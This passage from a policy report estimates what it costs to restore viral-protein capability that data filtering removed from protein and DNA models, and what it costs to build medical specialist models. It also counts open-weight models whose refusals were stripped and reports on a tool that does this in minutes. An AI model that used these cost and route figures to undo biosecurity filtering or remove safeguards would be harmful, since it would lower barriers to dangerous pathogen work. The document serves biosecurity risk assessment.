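| 150 million | 8% lower | 0.29–0.44 | $0.96–1.45 |
| 650 million | 15% lower | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 23% lower | 14–24 | $47–79 |

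The two smallest models took few resources to restore, mainly because they had lost almost nothing. Even when trained on viral data, they were too small to learn much about viral proteins. Larger models learn more from viral data, so they lose more when it is filtered out. On a test that ranks mutations by their effect, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes, while the score of a model trained with a slightly narrower filter rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models gained almost exactly the same amount.

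The amount of computing needed also varies among groups of viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the table's figures are for a group that recovered slowly, and several others needed less than half as much computing.

### From operations to dollars

To turn operations into dollars, Maiwald and colleagues start from the top speed of an H100 processor, 989 × 10¹² operations a second, and assume that training achieves 34% of it:

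989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour

One GPU-hour therefore supplies about 1.21 exaFLOPs. For the largest model, 14–24 exaFLOPs takes about 12–20 GPU-hours. At $4 an hour, this costs $47–79, calculated from the unrounded figures.

The true cost is probably a little lower. Meta's developers reported 38–43% utilisation when they trained Llama 3, and the formula for counting operations overstates the work by treating every protein as the maximum length the model can handle. But at the higher rental price of $5 an hour used in earlier estimates, the cost would be about $60–100, somewhat more than the roughly $50 for restoring biology text to a language model over twice the size.

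The range is wide because the researchers tested the largest model only four times during fine-tuning, and it recovered between the third and fourth tests. The ability to rank mutations came back sooner, after 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs of compute, or about $16–23.

Labour is extra. At the researcher's pay used earlier, a single day would cost about $1,260, some sixteen times the upper estimate.

### Why larger models cost more to restore

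A larger model needs more operations per token under the 6 × N × D formula, and it may also need more tokens to recover. The 650-million-parameter model is 4.3 times as large as the 150-million-parameter model, but its recovery took 9 to 16 times as much compute. The smaller model had recovered after roughly 0.26–0.39 billion tokens, while the larger one needed 0.92–1.05 billion.

Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they had a bigger gap to close, which outweighed the faster learning.

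The evidence for that explanation is weaker at the largest sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model recovered after between 0.79 and 1.31 billion tokens of training, and the 650-million-parameter model's entire range falls within those limits. Each token took 4.1 times as much computing for the larger model, which could account for the entire increase in total computing between the two. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may have affected the trend.

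They suggest the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If a model ten times the size of the largest one tested needed the same number of tokens, restoring its performance would cost $470–790. If it also needed ten times as many tokens, the cost would be $4,700–7,900. That might put off a hobbyist, but a small company or a university laboratory could easily afford it.

Longer original training might raise these figures too. Maiwald and colleagues stopped at 150,000 steps, when the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening, while the developers of ESM-2 trained for 500,000. But fine-tuning the largest model took at most 0.4% as many tokens as its original training, so that share would have to rise a great deal before training from scratch became an alternative.

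### What recovery did to the rest of the model

Filtering changed the typical probability for the correct amino acid in non-viral proteins by less than 1% at every model size. Fine-tuning on viral proteins did slightly more harm, lowering that probability by 1–3% at 650 million parameters. The improvement on the viral proteins most affected by the filter was much larger, with the restored models closing a gap of 30–36%.

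The same fine-tuning also had a positive side effect, raising non-viral scores by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on a test of which parts of a folded protein touch each other.

On the mutation tests, the average score after fine-tuning matched the unfiltered model's, but some individual scores remained lower. The largest shortfall on any test at the end of fine-tuning was 0.136, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks mutations exactly as the laboratory measurements do and 0 means no relation. Performance on a particular protein could therefore be less well restored than the average suggests.

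The language-model experiment left open whether a restored model is as good a starting point for further training as one that never lost the data. Maiwald and colleagues tested this at the largest model size by giving the restored, unfiltered and still-filtered models the same further training on laboratory measurements. On viral proteins held back from that training, the restored model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model finished 0.063 behind. By this measure, restoring the data through fine-tuning removed essentially all of the disadvantage.

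### Data that the public has already paid for

Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. They consider this reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public, but caution that it may not be for other kinds of model. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) attributes the national biological databases to significant long-term investment in laboratories, computing and specialist staff. A person fine-tuning a model can use this data for only the cost of downloading it.

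The data also needs little preparation. Database curators have already put the sequences into a standard format, and nobody has to write questions or mark responses, because the hidden letter in each sequence is already known. For the biology papers, selection alone might have cost about $82,000.

Restoring virus data to protein models is therefore at the cheap end of capability training. The most expensive training requires knowledge that nobody has collected, such as the troubleshooting experience behind OpenAI's commissioned test. Obtaining that data would cost far more than the processors.

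Public data has limits as well. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) describe biological data as "redundant, noisy, and sparse". They trained models on yearly snapshots of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, though not in every year. For one well-studied bacterial protein, models trained only on sequences still didn't consistently beat a simpler method that used laboratory measurements.

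Such measurements are harder to get than sequences because each one requires an experiment. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) assume that these measurements matter most for dangerous capabilities, because cells and organisms are so complex that genetic information alone may be a poor guide to what a virus does. They acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that their proposal would need revising if this approach worked broadly.

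The proposal would restrict access to a small class of newly created data while leaving most biological data open. It responds to a weakness that Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes: if a developer leaves data out of a model but the data stays on the web, other people can download both and combine them. Restrictions can't do much about sequences that many people have already copied, but they could make future data hard for outsiders to obtain.

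The National Academies report argues that restricting data would hinder research. Nobody can pick out in advance the data points that would enable a harmful prediction without also losing useful ones, it says, so the main option is to exclude large amounts. Maiwald and colleagues' results answer part of this objection, since filtering barely affected non-viral proteins and, at 650 million parameters, mostly affected only the groups of viruses it removed. But filtering does hinder vaccine researchers, who need a model that works well on viral proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to restricted data in secure computing environments.

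### Evo 2 and what the recovered scores are worth

Two studies have fine-tuned Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA instead of proteins. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and people from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that fine-tuning on excluded data improved the model's predictions for viruses it had not seen. The model also gained some ability to recognise variants that evade immunity. It scored 0.6, which means it would rank a variant that evades immunity above one that doesn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it couldn't measure how much of the lost ability came back.

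Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also measured the computing required, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. In the easiest case, the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 learned to predict close relatives of its new training data as well as it predicted harmless DNA after 0.72 GPU-hours, which costs less than $3 at $4 per GPU-hour. The training transferred much less well to more distant relatives, and in one test far longer training brought no significant improvement.

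Predicting the effects of mutations took more work and gave a weaker result. After 28.9 GPU-hours, which cost about $116, the average correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements had risen from 0.034 to 0.164. This is nearly a fivefold increase, but the new correlation still accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how the measurements rank the mutations.

Wei and colleagues also found signs that the filtered model had relevant knowledge before any fine-tuning. If it did, some of the fine-tuning in these experiments may have drawn out an ability the model already had, which is cheaper than teaching a new one.

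In their plain-language summary of *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call Evo 2's predictive abilities "too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized today". The same caution applies to the ESM-2 models. On one set of viral proteins, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.14 with laboratory measurements, compared with about 0.26 for the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning can close that gap for under $80, but the restored model still predicts poorly which mutations matter. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so a better-designed model might recover to a higher level, at a cost nobody has measured here.

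No benchmark yet converts any of these scores into a chance of success in a laboratory. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* describes researchers who used AI models, including Evo 2, to design viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked when the researchers built them, so these models can help experts get real results. But the team still had to turn each design into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it, and the cost of GPU-hours doesn't include that work.

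## Medical language models: what a legitimate specialist model costs

Nobody publishes the full cost of building expert capability in a hazardous field, but developers of medical models document much of their costs. They gather and clean medical text, continue training a general model on it, collect examples of good answers, and have specialists test the result, then make changes and repeat the process. Two projects at EPFL, a Swiss university, and Google's MedGemma models show which of these stages are expensive and how much the models improve.

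### Collecting the text

For *MEDITRON-70B*, the first EPFL team (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) started from Llama 2 and gathered 48.1 billion tokens of mostly medical text. Nearly all of it came from PubMed, the largest public collection of medical research, which supplied about 5 million full papers and the abstracts of 16 million more. The team added some 46,000 clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to diagnose and treat particular conditions. About 1% of the corpus was general text, included to help the model retain what it had already learned.

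The text was free to download, so the cost of this stage was mostly labour. The team wrote programs to copy the guidelines from 16 sources, then removed duplicates, web addresses and broken characters. Only eight of the sources allow redistribution, so anyone who wants the whole collection has to gather the rest themselves.

The doctors' only task at this stage was to score each type of publication for quality and practical usefulness, such as 1 for a guideline, 0.5 for a randomised trial and 0 for a report on a single patient. The team then repeated the higher-scoring papers more often in a trial run. The resulting model averaged 54.7% on medical exam questions, compared with 54.6% for a model trained on the same papers without the weighting.

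Hernández Cano and colleagues suggest that the weighting may still have made the model's answers more useful in a clinic, which exam questions wouldn't reveal. They had already paid for specialist judgment, but they skipped the tests that might have shown this benefit because those would need more expert opinions "that are hard to collect".

More of that judgment might have changed the guideline collection. About 71% of its articles came from WikiDoc, a crowdsourced reference site. For the second EPFL project, described in *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) asked four physicians to review their method of generating training data. After the review, they excluded WikiDoc as low-quality evidence, among other changes.

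### Continuing the training

The final training run for the 70-billion-parameter Meditron took 332 hours on 128 of Nvidia's A100 processors, or 42,496 GPU-hours. The usual formula gives nearly the same figure:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 48.1 billion tokens ≈ 2.0 × 10²² operations

An A100 can perform at most 312 × 10¹² operations a second, and the run achieved 42.3% of that. At that rate, the work should take about 42,500 GPU-hours.

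At $5 an hour, the run would cost about $212,000. This estimate is somewhat high because the A100 is older than the processors that rent for $5, but the cost would still be tens of thousands of times the $2.50 that Volkov gives as the upper limit for removing refusals from a Llama model of the same size.

The team also tried six mixtures of text on the 7-billion-parameter model before choosing one. If each trial went through its mixture once, at the same efficiency as the final run, the six took about 21,500 GPU-hours in total, half as many as the final run. Adding 10 billion tokens of code, which some researchers had expected to improve reasoning, lowered the average score from 56.2% to 49.0%.

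The machine-learning work was substantial too. The paper has twenty authors, and the team had to extend Nvidia's training software to handle Llama 2. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, employing five people for one month would cost about $137,500.

This stage has since become much cheaper, mainly because developers now often skip the huge text corpus. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google added no further medical text when it continued pretraining MedGemma, because the general Gemma 3 model had already learned from a large and varied collection. The 27-billion-parameter text-only version went straight to the last stage of training, on medical questions and answers.

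Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did much the same with several general models. Their corpus has 601,519 examples but only 150 million tokens, about 0.3% as many as the 2023 corpus. Training Apertus, a Swiss general model with 70 billion parameters, on this corpus took 213 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,065. Their six main runs took 723 GPU-hours in total, or about $3,600. The $1,065 run costs over 400 times as much as Volkov's removal of refusals, but a single doctor could afford it.

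### A bill for the specialists

Training is now cheap enough that specialist labour can easily be the largest cost. HealthBench, a public test of health conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025, shows how much labour a good test can take. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It contains 5,000 conversations, with marking criteria written by physicians. If each conversation took a physician one hour, the work would cost $500,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for scientists, though physicians may well charge more.

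A smaller project needs both training examples and a test. The estimate below is for a team that commissions 5,000 training examples and 500 test cases and trains the model five times. After each run, two specialists compare the new version's answers to 200 questions with the old version's. The quantities and times are assumptions, not figures from a real project.

| Specialist work | Time allowed | Hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
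|---|---|---|---|
| Write 5,000 training examples | 30 minutes each | 2,500 | $250,000 |
| Have a second specialist check them | 12 minutes each | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Write 500 test cases with marking criteria | 1 hour each | 500 | $50,000 |
| Compare answers after each of five runs | 12 minutes per pair of answers | 400 | $40,000 |
| Total | | 4,400 | $440,000 |

That is more than two years of full-time work for one person. The processors for five runs like the Apertus one would cost about $5,300, so the specialists would cost more than 80 times as much. Doubling their pay or the time allowed would double their cost.

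Real projects usually avoid most of this by using existing questions. MedGemma's text training used about 198,500, most of them from Indian medical entrance exams. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used almost the same public sets. These collections exist because large numbers of students take medical exams and many of the questions are published. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used also already existed, but a narrower field may have nothing comparable.

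Developers also economise on testing. Google had one radiologist compare 306 of MedGemma's chest X-ray reports with the original reports. At ten minutes per comparison and $100 an hour, this would take 51 hours and cost $5,100. The radiologist judged that 81% of MedGemma's reports would lead to the same clinical decision or a better one. But this was one person's opinion, and the radiologist knew which reports the model had written.

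### How much the models improve

Meditron's six-figure training run raised its average score on medical tests from 60.8% to 63.3%. Over half of that gain came from a single test, PubMedQA, which consists of questions about abstracts of medical papers. The training corpus contained many such abstracts, so the model may have improved mainly at reading them. On a set of medical questions from a general exam, the score rose by only 0.2 points.

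With a further stage of training and a vote among several answers to each question, Meditron reached 70.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Llama 3.1, a general model of the same size, soon surpassed it, scoring 84.3% in Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' tests without any medical specialisation.

Others had already noticed this pattern. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found that the adaptation had limited impact. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues made similar comparisons in 2026 and got mixed results. The table gives average percentage scores before and after medical training. The medical average covers four multiple-choice tests and HealthBench, and the general average covers three tests of knowledge, reasoning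 and instruction following.

| General model | Medical version | Medical average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Meditron | 55.5 → 54.9 | 71.0 → 45.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MediPhi | 44.9 → 44.3 | 49.0 → 45.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | MedGemma | 55.2 → 57.9 | 66.9 → 64.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Fully Open Meditron | 55.2 → 56.5 | 66.9 → 59.4 |
| Apertus, 70B | Fully Open Meditron | 44.9 → 51.4 | 54.1 → 40.7 |
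| OLMo-2, 32B | Fully Open Meditron | 45.9 → 51.1 | 55.2 → 56.9 |
| EuroLLM, 22B | Fully Open Meditron | 48.9 → 49.6 | 52.6 → 51.6 |
| Apertus, 8B | Fully Open Meditron | 33.6 → 46.9 | 51.5 → 45.2 |
| EuroLLM, 9B | Fully Open Meditron | 30.0 → 41.5 | 45.7 → 41.5 |

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues consider gains above 2.5 points clearly significant, and five of the nine models gained more than that. Two got slightly worse. The two smallest models that the team trained gained the most, and more than half of their gains came from PubMedQA. Before the training, both had scored 40% or below on that test, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe". Some of what they learned may have been how to answer in the expected form.

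Eight of the nine models also lost general ability. The trained 70-billion-parameter Apertus lost 13.4 points, mostly because it became much worse at following instructions. Adding general examples to the medical training data restored most of its ability to follow instructions, but its HealthBench score fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, almost the same as before medical training. A developer may need several runs to find an acceptable balance, and has to test both medical and general ability after each one.

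Google's own results show the same limits in smaller models. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares MedGemma with Qwen3-VL, a general model from Alibaba, at 4 billion parameters each. Qwen3-VL scores higher on all six text tests, including MedQA, where it scores 76.8% to MedGemma's 69.1%. Google had adjusted the wording of its questions to suit MedGemma, so the comparison probably did not disadvantage it.

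On images, by contrast, MedGemma 1.5 scored 70.0% on questions about tissue samples, compared with 41.8% for Qwen3-VL. On three-dimensional MRI scans, it scored 64.7%, compared with 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's far larger general model. Some of these tests use images from the same collections as its training data, which gives MedGemma an advantage, but the differences are large.

The likely reason is access to data. Medical text is largely public, and general models have probably learned from much of it already. Google's additional training data included more than 600,000 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system, each with its written report, and 335,825 images of tissue slides with the final diagnosis. Specialists had written those reports while treating patients, so the hospitals had already paid for the labour. An outsider can't download that material and would have to persuade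 a hospital to share it or pay specialists to produce it again.

### New facts and false answers

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also make it less truthful. The best-known study of this problem, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly and give more false answers as the share of new facts in their training data rises, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

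Later studies mostly confirm this and offer explanations. One, cited in the 2025 paper, found that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it imitates the training answers to other questions it couldn't answer before fine-tuning. Those answers were confident and correct, so the model responds confidently even though it may be wrong. Another study found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so a model that has just learned the name of a drug might give it for the wrong disease. By 2026 researchers were looking for remedies, as in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

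*Gradual Learning* (2024) summarises the same research as showing that fine-tuning on facts a model could probably already answer improves its accuracy and protects its older knowledge. This is awkward for someone buying training data, because those examples do the least to fill gaps. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did get a model to learn hundreds of missing codes, so new facts can be added, but this takes more passes through the data and more checking for false answers afterwards, much of which requires a specialist.

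### Why judgment is hard to buy cheaply

In one of Google's examples, MedGemma recommended a drug for a patient with advanced lung cancer and gave detailed reasons. A practising oncologist agreed that the drug was a correct choice, but pointed out that newer combinations had shown more benefit than the drug alone, and that the answer discussed the cancer in the patient's bones without mentioning bone-modifying drugs. Most readers without medical training would not have noticed either problem.

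A trainer who can't see such faults can't choose good examples or tell when to stop training. Meditron's average score on medical tests had risen by only 0.7 points after 31 billion tokens, about two-thirds of the way through training. Most of the gain came in the last third, so somebody watching the scores could reasonably have given up too early.

Marking exams is free, but relying on exam scores instead of judgment can lead to choosing the wrong model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used another AI model, the teacher, to write worked answers for training, and tried two teachers on Apertus. The model trained with Qwen3-30B as the teacher averaged 56.2% on the multiple-choice tests, and the one trained with gpt-oss-120b averaged 54.3%. On the open-ended conversations in HealthBench, however, the Qwen-taught model scored 14.4%, less than half of what Apertus had scored before any medical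 training, while the gpt-oss-taught model scored 40.1%.

MedGemma shows a milder version of this. Compared with the general Gemma 3, it gained 9.9 points on MedQA and lost 3.8 on HealthBench.

Average scores can also hide dangerous errors, so a developer couldn't use them to identify which patients a model would fail. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year but were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

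Hiring one expert isn't enough either, because experts disagree. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had access to existing ratings from 204 people, who had compared pairs of answers to clinical questions. Leaving out ties, the average agreement between one rater and the rest was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. A careful test therefore needs several specialists for each question, which multiplies the labour cost.

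### Machine-written examples and machine judges

An obvious objection is that strong general models can now write the training data and mark the answers. Writing and checking the examples accounts for $350,000 of the $440,000 estimate. If an AI model could do both, the specialist model would cost $90,000, and using AI to mark its answers might reduce that further.

Developers already rely heavily on machine-written data. For MedGemma, Google had a larger model write about 200,000 new questions, showing it five existing ones each time as examples. Google then trained MedGemma to imitate the larger model's answers. In Fully Open Meditron, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 385,000 of the examples, 64% of the total. For questions with a known answer, the team gave it up to eight attempts to write a worked solution that reached that answer. Checking against the known answer catches some errors without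 a doctor.

The four physicians checked only three question-and-answer pairs for each set of instructions given to gpt-oss-120b. This was still useful, because one correction to the instructions could improve thousands of examples. For instance, they found that warnings against outdated treatments could exclude the standard care in poorer countries. But they couldn't catch individual wrong answers in the examples they didn't check.

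The team also measured what each part of the data contributed by leaving out one part at a time. The trained Apertus's medical average fell by 4.0 points without the existing exam questions, by 1.1 without the machine-written exam questions, and by 0.1 without the machine-written patient cases. It rose by 0.6 without the questions based on guidelines. The last three changes are small enough to be mostly chance.

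The human-written questions accounted for most of the improvement, though they made up barely a third of the examples. That comparison slightly understates the value of the machine-written data, because the patient cases were meant to improve open-ended answers, and they did. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Apertus 79.6% of the time, but only 75.5% when the patient cases were left out of training. Leaving out the existing exam questions lowered that figure further, to 73.4%.

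Using an AI judge instead of a specialist saves money. The EPFL team used one to make 12,602 comparisons for every pair of models. At 12 minutes per comparison, a specialist would need 2,520 hours per pair, at a cost of $252,000. The judge's agreement with the human raters was 0.49, slightly below the 0.54 of a typical rater.

The AI judge did much worse on safety. On a five-point scale, people scored the answers they preferred 0.76 points higher for harmlessness than the answers they rejected. For the AI judge the difference was 0.03, so it hardly took harm into account. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say its verdicts can't show whether a model is safe enough for use.

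Two verdicts published as good examples are also less convincing than intended. In one, a radiologist at a hospital in Lausanne asks how to scan an injured cyclist. The judge prefers the answer that mentions the hospital's advanced scanner and software, and praises it for fitting the setting. The radiologist had mentioned no such equipment, and the verdict shows no sign that the judge checked whether the hospital has it. In the other, the judge criticises an answer for omitting a blood marker, then two sentences later credits it with correctly identifying that marker.

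The choice of judge can change whether training appears to have worked. For the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM, the medical version's win rate over the original was 67%, 54% or 44%, depending on which of three AI judges was used. For Apertus, where the improvement was larger, all eight judges favoured the medical version.

More recent work has an AI judge mark each answer against a list of specific criteria, so that marking depends less on general impressions. *ConRub-Med* (2026) used such criteria as the reward in reinforcement learning. Two experts rated 99.3% of the criteria from its full method as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% when a single generator produced them. The 4-billion-parameter model it trained scored 32.7 points higher than a general Qwen model on the hardest part of HealthBench. This is strong evidence that machine-written criteria can replace a good deal of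 specialist labour. But HealthBench also marks answers against criteria, so the model was tested on much the same thing it was trained to do. A list of criteria can also omit the most important danger even if everything on it is relevant.

Machine-written data is also limited by the ability of the model that writes it. In EPFL's medical tests, gpt-oss-120b averaged 62.5%, and the best model trained on its examples averaged 56.5%. Anyone who has a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can run gpt-oss-120b and get better medical answers without training anything. The EPFL models are still worth building for people who need a smaller model or want to inspect all its training data. For a skill that no available model has, the examples would have to come from people who have it.

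## Which actors can meet each cost

The six costs are data, computing, machine-learning skill, subject expertise, testing, and hardware to run the finished model. The table shows what five kinds of actor could obtain. It splits capability training by whether the training material already exists or specialists still have to write it.

| Actor | A model without refusals | Training on existing material | Training on new expert material |
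|---|---|---|---|
| Person with no technical skill | Yes, by copying one or paying for access | No | No |
| Hobbyist | Yes | Probably, for small models | Only in a field the hobbyist knows |
| Small skilled team | Yes | Yes | Only in a field a member knows |
| Company or university laboratory | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| State | Yes | Yes | Yes, given time |

Counts of published models and timed removals support the entries on refusals. Research teams have trained models on existing material and reported the costs, but applying their results to hobbyists is an inference. The published examples of new expert material come from companies and laboratories, so the other entries in the last column are inferences from price.

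### A person with no technical skill

Somebody else has already met the first five costs of removing refusals from most popular open-weight models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counts over 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, whose refusals people had removed by editing the weights directly, up from about 600 in 2024. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report from the same month, says people had made over 3,500 models with a single automated tool and downloaded them 13 million times. Both numbers come from the tool's developer. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, though downloads don't measure the number of users, since programs often fetch the same file repeatedly.

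10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models without refusals on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, which other accounts had compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs says copies of that account's models are still in circulation.

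The counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), whose figures run to March 2025, had already found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000. Its definition is broader and includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which their developers never trained to refuse. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort 17,727 candidates in one pass, with no human check. It also counted entries on the site, so it may have counted the same weights more than once. The exact totals are therefore doubtful, but all are in the thousands.

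The copier still needs hardware, which is cheap for small models. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. His company sells protection against this kind of risk, but the claim is plausible for a small model, since 8 billion parameters at one byte each take up 8 gigabytes.

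A paying customer doesn't need the hardware either, because the seller pays for the processors. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes a company that offers altered versions of large open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, through a web page. The company says it wants to help people who defend computer systems, and it has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Another service in 10a Labs' study charges $0.20 per million input tokens. Hadley had warned about hosted services like these.

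Customers and copiers get uneven results. An earlier survey that 10a Labs cites found that models of this kind complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so many published copies still refuse fairly often. A user can try another copy, but someone without subject knowledge can't tell which copy gives correct answers.

Some of these users would get answers without an altered model, so removing refusals would matter less to them. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and found that about a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. All but two of the models still had their developers' refusals. The pilot used one response per prompt and covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had catalogued.

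This person could not add expert capability through training, because they could not set up the run, choose the examples or mark the results. This is an inference, but a safe one for now.

### What a novice can do with a capable model

A person may have a willing, knowledgeable model and still be unable to carry out its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that developers use to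 detect and block hazardous exchanges.

The participants had goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning, and producing a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. This difference is too small to show that AI helped or hindered, but the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

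The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

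The low completion rate is the trial's main weakness. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study's organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so a real project would be harder. But the study may understate how much AI can help, because the participants had only four hours of training in using it, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and models have since improved. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

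The paper attributes the weak effect to novices being unable to recognise a wrong answer or not knowing what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a hand movement or a healthy cell. An expert could have discarded the bad suggestions and used the good ones, so the same model may help an expert much more. The trial had no experts, so that comparison is also an inference.

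These results are relevant to open-weight models, which have since reached a similar general level. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 and 146.7 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which the participants could use from the first day. A novice who downloaded a version of Kimi K2.5 without refusals would have roughly the general capability that the trial provided, though the index doesn't measure biology separately. The novice would still lack practical skill, which isn't among the six costs because neither modification supplies it.

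### A hobbyist

A hobbyist here means someone comfortable with computers who has a gaming machine and a few hundred dollars but no training in machine learning. Until late 2025, skill was the main obstacle to removing refusals at home. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models with refusals removed per month in the 22 months before an automated tool appeared, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

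The tool accounts for only part of that growth. It produced about 54% of the originals in early 2026, which would leave about 155 a month made in other ways, still well above 89. A steady supply of new open-weight models and growing demand may explain the rest.

Journalists at the Financial Times used the tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 and finished in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The main published version has 70 billion parameters, too many for most home computers, so the journalists may have used a smaller version or rented a processor. In either case, the computing costs a few dollars at most at the prices Volkov and Young reported. A hobbyist can therefore remove refusals from a small model but can't test the result carefully, which most hobbyists don't need to do.

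That tool is an ordinary program that repeats a fixed process. Capability training varies more from case to case, and many people expect its technical work to be taken over by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. AI companies are training their models to do machine-learning work, so it should be one of the skills agents acquire early. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to 2025, found that the best systems could complete software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour. Later systems can do more. Setting up a small fine-tuning run on a prepared dataset is a task of about that size, and an agent can check much of its own work by seeing whether the program runs and whether the test score rises.

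The claim about machine-learning skill is therefore credible, although none of this evidence comes from hobbyists training a model with an agent's help. Agents may fail at the less routine work in a large run, such as the changes the EPFL team had to make to Nvidia's software.

Agents also reduce the need for subject expertise, but less evenly. AISI reports that models passed its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. That helps with collecting documents and writing factual questions, but judging practical work is harder. OpenAI's trained gpt-oss still trailed experts at working out why an experiment had failed, and the AI judge in EPFL's medical tests hardly took harm into account. Wrong judgments like these produce no error message, so the hobbyist has no sign of a problem.

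A hobbyist whose agent is expert enough to train a second model can usually ask the agent for answers instead, as with gpt-oss-120b in medicine. Training a second model makes sense mainly when the first is closed and refuses to answer, is too expensive to use, or keeps records that the hobbyist wants to avoid. But a closed model that refuses to answer questions in a field may well also refuse to write training examples for it.

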